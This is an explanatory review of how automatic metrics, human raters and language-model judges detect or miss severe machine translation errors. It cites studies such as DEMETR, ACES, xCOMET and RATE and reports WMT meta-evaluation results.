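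The table below shows how often each metric scored the better translation higher, averaged over the kinds of error. Ties again count as failures. The last column covers errors that Amrhein and colleagues call hallucinations, mostly nonsense words and wrong numbers, names, dates and units.

| Metric | All mistranslations | Wrong numbers, names, dates, units and similar |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 39% | 29% |
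| COMET, 2020 version | 69% | 51% |
| COMET, 2022 version | 78% | 73% |
| CometKiwi (2022, no reference) | 82% | 75% |

The 2020 version of COMET did about as well as chance on the second group. The 2022 version did much better, partly because it combines an ordinary COMET model with one also trained to mark wrong words. Some pairs in this group are unreasonably hard. For example, if the source contains "100 feet", a metric has to score "30.5 metres" above "100 metres", which requires arithmetic.

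CometKiwi came out ahead without using a reference, partly because a reference can be vaguer than the source. The German "Bäckerin" is a female baker, but an English reference will usually say only "baker". A metric that relies on the reference then has no basis for penalising "the male baker". On a set of such ambiguous cases, CometKiwi gave the better translation a higher score about 84% of the time, compared with about 67% for the 2022 version of COMET. Some other metrics mostly favoured one gender regardless of the source.

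### Critical errors in real translations

The errors in DEMETR and most of those in ACES are artificial. Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024), in *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, collected real ones from Google's English translations of Arabic tweets about depression and suicide. They trained a program to recognise signs of mental illness in English posts and ran it on the translations. Where the original tweet was labelled as depressed or suicidal but the program found no such signs in the translation, a bilingual annotator looked for the cause. They found about 800 critical errors this way.

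In one translation, "I really want to commit suicide" became "I really don't want to commit suicide", because the writer had used an Arabic negative particle for emphasis. In another, the Gulf Arabic word for "I want" became "my father", so a writer's wish to die became a report of a death in the family. Both translations are fluent, and someone monitoring the English text for people at risk would miss both writers.

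The translations averaged 0.91 on BERTScore, although each contained a critical error. This figure exaggerates the metric's failure, because BERTScore gives high scores to almost anything. Saadany and colleagues also report a rescaled version, on which unrelated sentences score around 0 and these translations averaged 0.51. The two averages imply that unrelated sentences score about 0.82 on the original scale, so 0.91 is only halfway between unrelated and perfect. On SacreBLEU, a standard version of BLEU, the translations averaged 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be an ordinary score for a decent system.

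Most of the metrics in the study gave their highest scores to translations whose errors changed very little text, such as a dropped word, a wrong preposition or a reversed negation. One would expect this of metrics that mainly measure similarity to a reference. The study has no comparison group of correct translations, so it cannot show how much the errors lowered any metric's scores.

### Repairs

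BLEU reacts to any changed word and COMET accounts for synonyms, so it is natural to combine them. *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) tried three ways. The first was a weighted average of BLEU, chrF and COMET, with 93% of the weight on COMET. The second added the BLEU and chrF scores as inputs to COMET's network, which could then learn when to rely on them. The third labelled each piece of a word in the translation by whether it matched the reference, and gave COMET these labels.

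The gains were small. On the critical errors in DEMETR, COMET alone ranked 95.8% of pairs correctly, and the three combinations ranked 96.5% to 97.0% correctly. On ACES, only the version with labels beat ordinary COMET overall, and the version with additional inputs did clearly worse. Training COMET on artificial errors worked better on ACES than any of the combinations, but slightly reduced its accuracy on the critical errors in DEMETR. Word overlap helps when a correct translation would use the same number or name as the reference, but it favours the wrong translation when the correct one is worded differently.

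Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) made a larger change in *XCOMET*, a metric that gives a score like COMET's but also labels every piece of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. They note that human-annotated data contain few critical errors, so they added artificial hallucinations and DEMETR's planted errors to the training data.

The labels count towards the final score. xCOMET adds up 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 10 for each critical one, and turns the total into a second score:

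error score = (25 − penalty points) / 25, but never below 0

The final score is a weighted average in which this error score counts for 2/9. The other 7/9 come from three ordinary predictions, which use the source, the reference or both. One critical error lowers the error score by 0.4, which lowers the final score by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score drops further only if the ordinary predictions also drop.

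In practice these did react. Guerreiro and colleagues planted errors in English translations from Chinese and Hebrew in which xCOMET had found nothing wrong. Reversed negations, wrong numbers and wrong names typically lowered the final score by about 0.2. The table shows how often the larger of the two xCOMET models marked no error at all:

| Planted error | Chinese to English | Hebrew to English |
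|---|---|---|
| Reversed negation | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Wrong number | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Wrong name | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Added text | 10.7% | 7.4% |
| Words replaced by a language model | 17.0% | 3.9% |

This improves on the metrics that Amrhein and Sennrich tested, especially for numbers. xCOMET is also good at recognising hallucinations. On a set of about 3,400 German-to-English translations with many kinds of error, the larger model ranked a hallucination below another translation 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the 2022 version of COMET. For hallucinations with no connection to the source, the figure was 96%. These are among the easiest severe errors for a metric to detect, because the whole sentence is wrong rather than one word.

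Naturally occurring errors are harder to find than planted ones. Guerreiro and colleagues compared the passages that xCOMET marked as errors in ordinary WMT translations with those that professional translators had marked. They measured the overlap with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. The larger model scored only 0.28, slightly higher than GPT-4 in late 2023. Part of the gap is due to disagreement about where an error begins and ends, and most of these errors were not severe. Still, the high success rates on planted errors are weak evidence that xCOMET can find other kinds of errors.

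### Severely wrong translations with higher scores than correct ones

Slang is one source of such errors. For *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts and had people rate them from 0 to 3. In one post, the writer asks how much something cost, using the word for "metre", which is Chinese internet slang for money. xCOMET gave a score of 0.880 to a translation that asks how many metres the other person bought.

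The averages were just as striking:

| Worst error, according to human annotators | Human rating (0 to 3) | xCOMET | CometKiwi | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.573 |
| Minor | 1.82 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.622 |
| Moderate | 1.19 | 0.764 | 0.603 | 0.615 |
| Severe | 0.29 | 0.743 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

All three metrics gave severely wrong translations a higher average score than error-free ones. Qiu and colleagues call this a "severity inversion" and say that scores increase as translations get worse, but their figures support only a narrower claim. For xCOMET, the whole increase occurs between translations with no error and those with a minor one. Among translations with errors, the score falls slightly as the errors get worse, from 0.765 to 0.743. The metric seems to penalise correct translations of slang more than it rewards severe errors.

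Consistent with this reading, the researchers argue that a literal translation of slang gets a high score because it stays close to the words of the source, while a good translation has to depart from them and gets a low one. The study used xCOMET for quality estimation, so the metric had no reference translation showing that "metres" meant money. A good reference might have helped, but the experiments with ACES suggest that it would not have solved the problem.

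These averages don't show how xCOMET would rank systems on ordinary text, because the researchers chose posts full of slang, wordplay and inside jokes, and balanced the sample so that each of the four human ratings was about equally common. Severe errors were therefore common in this test, and averaging did not hide them. The metric failed on individual translations, scoring 29% of the whole sample above 0.7 even though people had rated those translations 0 or 1. Since about half of the sample had such low ratings, nearly three in five of the bad translations got a high score.

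This failure is at least partly repairable. Qiu and colleagues trained a small language model as a judge on another 13,128 rated translations, at first with hints about the slang and later without them. Its average rating fell from 1.70 for error-free translations to 0.73 for severely wrong ones, though this gap is still much smaller than the one between the human ratings. The judge was also tested on the same kind of posts it was trained on, so a judge for medicine leaflets would need training on rated medicine leaflets.

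Lavie and colleagues report that the metrics at WMT in 2025 still had related problems. Test sets that several research teams built to expose weaknesses showed that some metrics gave credit to fluent text with irrelevant content, had systematic gender bias, or gave unstable scores to very poor translations. Programs that mark errors were also still much worse than people at locating them and judging their severity. Large language models were the best at ranking whole systems, but on individual segments they did worse than three older metrics that compare a translation with a reference, including chrF and BERTScore. The organisers found this surprising and could not fully explain it. The segment result matters more for severe errors, because a metric can rank systems well by their averages and still misjudge the one segment that contains the reversed warning.

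## What human raters miss before their ratings are averaged

Human raters, like automatic metrics, can miss seriously misleading errors. Researchers test metrics against human ratings, and metrics like COMET are also trained on them. If raters overlook a reversed warning, a metric has little chance of learning to penalise it. In its call for specialised test sets, WMT (2025) warns that seriously misleading flaws can get "hidden in the average" or "simply get missed altogether".

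A rater may miss a severe error, mark it as minor, or rate the segment highly anyway because it reads well. When several people rate the same segment and only one notices the error, the others' higher ratings may hide that person's low one.

### Who rates, and for how long

The choice of raters can change a ranking considerably. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in Chinese-to-English translations that crowd workers had already rated for WMT in 2020. The crowd workers had ranked a professional human translation last of nine entries, but the professional translators gave it the fewest penalty points for major errors, 2.81 per segment, compared with 4.26 to 5.08 for the eight machine systems. Part of the reason may be that the crowd workers compared each entry with another human translation instead of the Chinese source. But for English to German, where researchers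 and translators had rated against the source, the ranking also differed substantially from the professionals' ranking.

WMT now relies on trained annotators and translators, but they work fast. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025), by Popov, Negodin and colleagues, most of them at the Russian technology company Yandex, tested what raters would find if they worked more slowly. The study used 497 English segments from WMT's 2024 data, each with eight Russian translations, seven by highly rated systems and one by a person. Thirteen professional linguists marked the errors using a new scheme, RATE, which grades severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical). Levels 4 and 5 correspond to "major" in WMT's schemes. A second group, Yandex's in-house raters, had to speak English well but did not need a degree or experience in translation. They used ESA, as WMT's annotators had, with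 some added examples of major and minor errors.

| | WMT annotators | In-house raters | Professional linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Major errors marked per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors marked per segment | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |

The linguists marked about eight times as many major errors as WMT's annotators. The new scheme can explain little of this difference, because the in-house raters used WMT's scheme and marked almost as many as the linguists. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the scheme. Since the in-house raters needed no translation degree, time and care may matter more than formal qualifications. But the two Yandex groups marked partly different errors, as the in-house raters' marks covered only 52% of the linguists'.

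The figure of 34 seconds may not come from the Russian data. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ESA, reports the same time for English to German, and the RATE study breaks down its other times by type of text but not this one. For WMT's English-to-Russian ratings in 2025, the time was about 68 seconds, which is still short for reading a paragraph in two languages, comparing them and marking every error.

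### Are the additional marks real errors?

A linguist with six minutes and a detailed list of error types may mark things that another reader would accept, so more marks need not mean more real errors. The overlap between the groups doesn't settle whether the extra marks are real errors. The linguists' marks covered 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while the annotators' marks covered only 21% of the linguists'. But the 90% is inflated, because the researchers counted a segment as fully covered if the other group had marked no errors in it. WMT's annotators marked 0.65 errors per segment on average, so they must have left at least a third of the segments unmarked.

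Planted errors are better evidence because nobody can dispute that they are errors. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, for example turning "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" into "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Raters using ESA marked these errors in only 56% of cases, and raters using MQM in 76%. A wrong dose in a fluent sentence would presumably be harder to spot than random words.

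People also find more errors when they look again. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, a Google study, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators their own error marks to review without telling them whose they were. For Chinese to English, the translators deleted 11% of their marks and added 30% more. For English to German, they deleted 10% and added 41%. The same person did both rounds, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain the changes. After the second round, separate groups of raters agreed more about where the errors were, which suggests many of the new marks were justified.

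The gap between groups of raters also appears outside Yandex and in languages other than Russian. Kocmi and colleagues hired professionals with MQM experience to rate English-to-German translations, and these raters marked 0.53 errors per segment. WMT's own MQM annotators had marked 3.37 in the same translations. About a third of the errors marked by each group were major. WMT's annotations were more thorough in this case, so they are not uniformly careless.

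This evidence supports RATE's finding that quick ratings miss many real errors, but not the exact factor of eight. The study covers one language pair and uses annotators from one company, whose own translation system was among the eight entries and finished in the middle. An error can also be rated "major" without causing real harm. RATE's instructions let linguists rate a badly transcribed name at severity level 4, and inconsistent wording had an average severity of 4.5, higher than mistranslation. The 1.74 major errors per paragraph found in the best systems of 2024 were therefore probably not all dangerous.

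### The share of severe errors that raters find

A follow-up study, *Beyond Prompts* by Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), measured how many of the severe errors each kind of rater finds. Three linguists independently marked 600 translations, two for each of 300 English segments from WMT's 2024 and 2025 data. The researchers treated two linguists' marks as separate standards, compared the third linguist, the other raters and several programs with each standard, and averaged the two results.

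An error is severe here if the linguist who sets the standard put it at level 4 or 5. Recall is then

recall = severe errors that the other rater also marked / all severe errors in the standard

The other rater gets credit for finding an error if their mark overlaps it by even one character, whatever severity they assign, although each mark can count for only one error. For example, if "twice a day" in a medicine leaflet is a severe error in the standard, a rater who marked only "day" and called it minor still gets credit for finding it.

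| Rater | Severe errors found (recall) | Own severe marks confirmed (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 26.6% | 62.8% |
| In-house raters, one translation at a time | 49.8% | 57.1% |
| In-house raters, two translations side by side | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Third linguist | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| xCOMET, larger model | 33.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| Three language models combined | 82.0% | 70.6% |

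When WMT's annotators marked an error as severe, the linguists confirmed it almost as often as they confirmed each other's severe ratings. The annotators' main failing was that they marked too few errors. In the earlier example, one severe error per 1,000 outputs lowered the mean by 0.08 points. If raters notice only 26.6% of such errors and rate the translations containing the rest as if they were correct, the mean falls by just 0.02 points.

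The linguists' disagreement limits what these percentages can show. For about a third of the errors that one linguist considered severe, another made no mark. Sometimes the second linguist must have overlooked a real error, and sometimes the first must have been too strict, but the study could not distinguish these cases. A recall of 100% would therefore mean agreeing with every judgement of one linguist. A second linguist found 65.3% of the errors that the first considered severe, and WMT's annotators found about two fifths as many as the second linguist did.

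Raters seem to catch more errors when they see two translations at once. Doing so raised the in-house raters' recall by about six points, perhaps because a difference between the two draws attention to the spot where one is wrong. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) also found that annotators marked errors more consistently across translations when they saw them side by side. An error that both translations share would still be easy to miss.

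### Severe errors marked as minor

Finding an error is of limited use if the rater then treats it as trivial. Counting only marks at level 3 or above lowers the third linguist's recall from 65.3% to 54.0%. So of 100 errors that one linguist calls severe, another rates 54 at level 3 or higher and 11 at level 1 or 2, and leaves 35 unmarked. Some of the 54 would also lose most of their weight in an MQM score, which counts level 3 as minor.

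The linguists' threshold may have shifted between the two studies. They marked 0.75 errors per segment at the highest level in the first study but only about 0.27 in the follow-up, even though the researchers picked difficult segments for the follow-up. Newer translation systems probably account for part of the drop.

Agreement on severity is also poor outside Yandex. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study at Apple, measured how often two people marked overlapping text with the same severity. For major errors, the F1 score was 0.45 in WMT's MQM data from 2023 and 0.32 in its ESA data from 2025. Agreement was lower for minor errors, at 0.33 and 0.23. In the trial by Kocmi and colleagues, half of the errors marked in one round of MQM overlapped with errors from the other round, but only 24% overlapped and had the same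 severity.

The raters agreed almost perfectly on one part of the 2025 data, the translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these were in Modern Standard Arabic, and raters had instructions to give a zero to any translation in the wrong variety. Ratings are consistent when a fault is obvious and a clear rule covers it, but most severe errors are not obvious and have no such rule.

### High ratings despite severe errors

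Under ESA, a system's score comes from raters' overall ratings, from 0 to 100, not from the errors they mark. This helps because raters can react to an error without marking it. In the experiment with random words, ESA raters rated the damaged translation lower than the original in 86% of cases, although they had marked the nonsense in only 56%. The average rating fell from 79.5 to 52.6.

Fluent errors seem to affect ratings less. In the RATE study, the linguists rated accuracy separately from fluency, and their accuracy ratings averaged about 77. RATE's instructions describe scores from 70 to 89 as "good accuracy with few minor meaning issues", yet the same linguists had marked 1.74 major errors per segment. This is only suggestive, because an average can combine many good segments with a few terrible ones.

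Omissions are a clearer case. The linguists gave them an average severity of 3.58, the same as overly general translations. But the number of omissions in a segment had almost no relation to its accuracy rating. The correlation was −0.02, where −1 would mean that more omissions always went with a lower rating. For overly general translations it was −0.21, and for mistranslations −0.62. Rarity does not explain the difference, since omissions were slightly more common than overly general translations. The linguists noticed the omissions and considered them fairly serious, but apparently based their accuracy ratings on the text that was there.

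Ratings like these can still rank systems well. On the same translations, WMT's annotators gave the eight entries average ratings between 78 and 90, and the linguists gave them between 70 and 84. Both groups ranked the same four entries in the top half and put the other four in the same order. If raters miss severe errors at a similar rate in every system, the order hardly changes. A good ranking is therefore weak evidence that the raters found most of the severe errors.

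### Adding more raters

Averaging several raters' scores evens out differences in strictness, which can be large. The six professionals who rated Chinese-to-English translations for Freitag and colleagues had similar workloads, but the strictest deducted 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. The study averaged three raters per segment, so if only one of them marks a major error, the segment loses about 1.7 points (5/3) instead of 5.

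Adding more raters does not correct for missed errors. If each rater marks a given error with probability *q*, the expected deduction is 5*q* points, whether one person rates the segment or a hundred do. RATE reports a similar pattern after in-house raters annotated the whole data set two more times. The scores became more stable, but the mean penalty for the human translation rose only from 10.01 to 10.22 points.

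Voting can make matters worse. Assume that three raters work independently and miss errors at random. The chance that at least two of them mark an error is 3*q*² − 2*q*³, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)³. With the recall figures from the follow-up study, this gives:

| | One rater | At least two of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 26.6% | 17.5% | 60.5% |
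| Linguists | 65.3% | 72.2% | 95.8% |

A majority vote catches more errors than a single rater if each rater finds more than half of them, and fewer if each finds less than half. WMT's 2021 labels for critical errors came from a majority vote. Keeping every error that any rater marked catches far more, but it also keeps every rater's false alarms. The gain is smaller than the last column suggests, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for others too.

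Another option is to have one rater review another's marks. When Riley and colleagues tried this, the reviewers deleted 21% to 25% of their colleagues' marks and added 55% to 59% more. But reviewers can be too trusting. The researchers planted false "major" errors on randomly chosen words that no earlier rater had marked, and the reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German ones. One reviewer left 79% unchanged.

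### Language models as raters

Combining three language models gave the best result in the follow-up study, a recall of 82.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each listed the errors in a translation, and Claude then merged the lists. Each model received short instructions and two worked examples on which several linguists had agreed. The researchers estimate that this method costs $1,720 for 10,000 segments, compared with $48,920 for one linguist.

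The quality of the examples mattered. In an earlier test, GPT-5.2 matched the linguists slightly less well with WMT's own annotations as examples than with no examples. Raters' oversights can apparently carry over to models that learn from their annotations. This may also partly explain why xCOMET, which was trained on human annotations, found only a third of the severe errors.

The combined models found more of the severe errors each linguist had marked than another linguist did. Their own severe marks were also confirmed slightly more often, so they did not succeed just by marking everything. DeepSeek-V3.2 came closer to marking everything. It marked about six times as many major errors as a linguist but found only 60.7% of the severe ones.

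However, the scoring rule favours the models, because one shared character counts as a match and longer marks are more likely to match something. When the researchers gave credit only for the share of text that overlapped, precision across errors of all severities fell by about 6 points for the linguist's marks and by 14 to 20 points for three single-model versions. The models also underrate severe errors, much as people do. When marks below level 3 no longer counted, GPT-5.4's recall fell from 74.7% to 61.3%.

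The combination also found more major errors than a second human annotator in five other language pairs. For English to Chinese, the second annotator found only 17.8% of the major errors that the first had marked, while the models found 59.8%. But only 9% of the models' marks matched anything the first annotator had marked. The rest must include both false alarms and real errors that the annotator missed, and nobody can tell how many there are of each without checking them.

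Other studies of language models as raters are less encouraging. Almaghout and colleagues tested four other models on WMT's 2025 data and found that they agreed with people about major errors less than people agreed with each other (F1 scores of 0.21 to 0.22, compared with 0.32). The models also gave high ratings to translations that were meant to be in Egyptian Arabic but were in Modern Standard Arabic, although they were explicitly told to give these a zero. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because F1 penalises additional marks and recall does not. A developer who wants to rank systems needs both measures, but one looking for reversed warnings can tolerate many false alarms if a person checks them.

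In a small test, linguists at Yandex first marked errors alone, then revised their work after reading the models' reports. The number of marks rose from 5.60 to 7.04 per segment, but major errors rose only from 1.00 to 1.11, so most of the added marks were minor. The increase in major errors still amounts to about one for every nine segments, and the linguists had either missed these errors or not thought them major in their careful first reading.

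## Why the usual tests of metrics rarely test for severe errors

Before researchers rely on a metric, they check how well its scores agree with human ratings. Those ratings are imperfect because raters miss many severe errors. But even if raters caught every severe error, a metric that detected none of them could score almost perfectly on the usual checks.

### How researchers test a metric

Checking a metric against human ratings is called meta-evaluation. People rate several systems' translations of the same texts, the metric scores the same translations, and researchers calculate how closely the scores agree with the ratings. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) used WMT data from 13 to 15 systems per language pair, with about 1,300 to 1,900 rated segments for each system.

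*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes several changes WMT has made to the calculation. Until 2020 WMT relied mainly on correlation. Each system has a mean human rating and a mean metric score, and Pearson's correlation is 1 if these pairs lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The correlation is higher when the gaps between systems' metric scores are proportional to the gaps between their human ratings, but one extreme system can dominate the result. In an invented example by Deutsch and colleagues, a single extreme point gave a noisy metric a correlation of 0.99.

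From 2021 to 2023 WMT used pairwise accuracy:

pairwise accuracy = pairs of systems that the metric and the raters put in the same order / all pairs of systems

This rewards a metric for picking the right winner, whatever the margin, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 10.

Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy to account for how certain each result is, and WMT adopted it in 2024. For every pair of systems, a significance test produces a number *p* that is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and about 0.5 if the scores don't show which is better.

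soft pairwise accuracy = the average, over all pairs of systems, of 1 − |*p* from the human ratings − *p* from the metric|

If *p* is 0.01 for the raters and 0.40 for the metric, the metric picks the right winner but scores only 0.61 for that pair. The measure therefore rewards a metric for matching both the raters' conclusion and their confidence in it. If one system makes more severe errors than another but the raters overlook them and rate the two as equal, a metric that correctly scores the worse system lower loses credit.

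Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, point out that the usual system-level measures average each system's scores before comparing them with the human averages. A rare severe error barely changes a system's average, so it has little effect on the comparison.

WMT also tests metrics on single segments. The current measure compares translations of the same source text, two at a time:

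segment accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

Ties matter because many translations are equally good. In the English-to-German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, 53% of pairs had the same MQM score, mostly because neither translation contained an error. COMET almost never gives two translations exactly the same score, so the researchers added a step called tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they are within a threshold of each other. They choose the threshold that gives the metric its best result.

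Segment accuracy compares scores within each segment before any averaging, so it can register a severe error. But it gives every pair of translations the same weight, so it penalizes a metric no more for preferring a translation that reverses a warning to the correct one than for misjudging a comma.

### A metric that ignores every critical error

Suppose six systems each translate the same 1,000 segments, and perfect raters deduct 80 points for every critical error. A "blind" metric deducts nothing for critical errors but otherwise agrees exactly with the raters. A second metric deducts the full 80 points for every critical error but overrates the style of System C by 2 points.

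| System | Critical errors | Human mean | Blind metric | Rival metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 89.28 | 90.00 | 89.28 |
| B | 1 | 88.42 | 88.50 | 88.42 |
| C | 6 | 86.52 | 87.00 | 88.52 |
| D | 0 | 85.00 | 85.00 | 85.00 |
| E | 4 | 81.68 | 82.00 | 81.68 |
| F | 2 | 79.84 | 80.00 | 79.84 |

The blind metric puts all six systems in the right order, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. Its Pearson correlation with the human means is 0.998. The rival wrongly puts C above B, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, or 93%. Soft pairwise accuracy also depends on how much the scores vary from segment to segment. If the blind metric's score differences between two systems have a standard deviation of 15 points, its soft pairwise accuracy is about 99.6% and the rival's is about 96%. A researcher using either accuracy measure would choose the blind metric, even though it cannot detect a reversed warning.

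Segment accuracy would hardly help. The systems made 22 critical errors in 6,000 translations, and each faulty translation appears in five pairs. The blind metric can therefore get at most 110 of the 15,000 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is still at least 99.3%.

The blind metric ranks the six systems correctly in this example because their ordinary quality varies by 10 points, while critical errors lower no system's quality by more than 0.72 points. It would start to get the order wrong if the systems were within half a point of each other, or if one of them made a critical error in every twentieth segment.

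A metric can stop checking for a whole class of errors without changing how it ranks systems. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a metric that uses a language model to check for errors in three separate passes. One pass checks only for inconsistencies within a document, such as one person appearing under two names. When the researchers left this pass out, 10.1% of the segment scores changed, but the overall ranking of systems did not. Many of these inconsistencies were presumably harmless, and the researchers had no human ratings yet, so they compared the metric only with versions of itself.

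Popov and colleagues also measured how often each method in their study picked the better of two translations of the same text, judged by the linguists' error marks. xCOMET, which found only a third of the severe errors, picked correctly in 58.3% of pairs. GPT-5.4 with an older set of instructions called GEMBA-MQM found 45.0% of the severe errors but did almost the same on pairs, at 58.7%. With the researchers' own instructions, GPT-5.4 found about a third more of the severe errors than in-house raters who saw two translations side by side, but the raters picked the better translation slightly more often (68.0% to 67.0%). There were only 300 pairs, so differences of a few points in the rankings could be chance, but the differences in severe errors found are much larger.

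The choice of test texts can also make severe errors rarer. To save effort, WMT's organisers in 2025 had people rate only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF, which compares sequences of characters. If all systems translate a warning in nearly the same words but one of them drops the "not", chrF will score the translations as very similar, and raters may never see the warning.

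### Better and worse translations of the same text

In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) suspected that metrics did well in tests partly because some source texts are harder to translate than others. Hard texts mostly get bad translations, so a metric can do well by detecting which texts are hard. Someone who has to choose among several translations of the same text needs a metric that can rank those translations by quality.

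The researchers therefore calculated the correlation between metrics and MQM scores in three ways: for all translations together, among translations of the same text, and among translations of the same text when none of them had a major error. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of the scores themselves. These are the results for English to German:

| Metric | All translations together | Same text | Same text, no major errors |
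|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET (smaller model) | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| CometKiwi | 0.561 | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

The correlations of the four neural metrics fall by 21% to 35% when the translations being compared share a source text. The further drop in the last column is less worrying here, because that column includes only translations without major errors. These are often equally good, which leaves little to rank, and most severe errors would count as major and so be excluded.

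The study also tested whether metrics give top scores to translations in which people had found no errors. The researchers defined a top score as at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nine of the 15 metrics did not give error-free translations such a score. This threshold is strict for metrics that rarely use the top of their scale, because a score of 0.90 would be just as useful if it reliably meant "no errors". But the metrics that did give top scores also made mistakes. GEMBA-MQM was the best of them overall, but it often detected no errors in GPT-4's own translations where people had marked some.

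Agrawal and colleagues note that many of these data sets also do not mark critical errors separately. On those data sets, a metric cannot get a higher agreement score for distinguishing a reversed warning from an ordinary major error.

*PEAR*, by Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, presents a metric that takes a source text and two translations and predicts which is better and by how much. On WMT's 2024 data, it outperformed otherwise identical metrics that score one translation at a time. But it learns from differences between human ratings, so it can't learn to detect errors that raters overlook.

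### WMT's results in 2025

WMT's 2025 test covered 16 language pairs and 48 metrics, including general-purpose language models instructed to rate a translation. The table gives average results from Lavie and colleagues for eight of the metrics. Soft pairwise accuracy and segment accuracy cover the 14 language pairs with references. YiSi-1, like BERTScore, compares the meaning of words in the translation and the reference.

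| Metric | Ranking systems (soft pairwise accuracy) | Single segments (segment accuracy) | Finding catastrophic translations (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.48 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.49 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.40 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.41 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.38 |
| A program that reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.39 |
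| A program that reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 | 0.26 |

For the last column, the organisers defined a catastrophic translation as one that a rater scored below 10 out of 100. They looked at six language pairs with a notable share of such translations and chose the cut-off that gave each metric its best F1 score, which somewhat overstates how well the metrics perform. The column shows averages over the six pairs. A second human annotator reached 0.58.

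The order in that column is very different from the order for single segments. chrF ranked second on single segments but 31st of 45 at finding catastrophic translations, while Claude 4 ranked first at finding them despite having one of the lower segment accuracies. Ties may explain part of this. Language models often give round scores, and Deutsch and colleagues found that a GPT-4 metric gave the same score to between 47% and 70% of pairs. When a model gives 90 to two good translations that the raters scored 88 and 93, it loses accuracy, but it still catches a terrible translation if it gives that one a 5. A segment-level test is more relevant to severe errors than a ranking of systems, but a good result is still weak evidence that a metric can find them.

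WMT included the last two programs in the table as a warning signal. Without the source, a program cannot detect that "8pm" should be "8am". Even so, the one that reads only the translation had higher segment accuracy than GPT-4.1, and it beat CometKiwi, which reads both texts, at ranking systems and on single segments. Much of a program's score on these tests apparently comes from recognising text that looks well translated.

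The catastrophic translations in this test were also unusual, because many of those in Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian were in the wrong language, dialect or script, which is visible without the source. Roughly 60% of the Egyptian Arabic translations had this fault, so a program could reach an F1 score of about 0.75 by flagging every translation. For English to Russian, the two sets of human ratings hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic. The second annotator scored only 0.13, no better than the program that never reads the translation, so no metric could have done well against these ratings.

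A separate task tested whether programs could mark the errors in a translation and label each as minor or major. The best entry had an average F1 score of 13.5%, compared with 47.5% for a second human annotator. A program still earned half credit if it marked the right words but got the severity wrong, for example by labeling a reversed warning as minor.

The scoring also counted characters. A wrong digit in a dose is one character long, while an awkward phrase might be 40, so missing the phrase lowered a program's score 40 times as much as missing the digit.

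### What changed in 2026

WMT26 (2026) corrected part of this by matching whole errors one to one and averaging over them, so a wrong digit no longer counts for less because it is short. Major errors have a weight of 1 and minor errors 0.25. A metric that locates an error correctly but assigns the wrong severity still earns partial credit, and there is no separate level for critical errors.

Entries in the error-marking task also enter the score-prediction task automatically. The organisers convert the marked errors into a score by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, except that a major error covering the whole segment sets the score to 0. If a program marks only a reversed warning, as a major error within the segment, the translation gets 90, the same score as if the program had marked four clumsy phrases as minor errors.

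According to WMT26, the score-prediction task still ranks metrics by their correlation with human ratings, both for whole systems and for single segments. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a competition for metrics that score translations of spoken language, also measures correlation with human ratings. A new task departs further from this approach because programs have to identify error-free segments, which requires a decision about each translation instead of a ranking.

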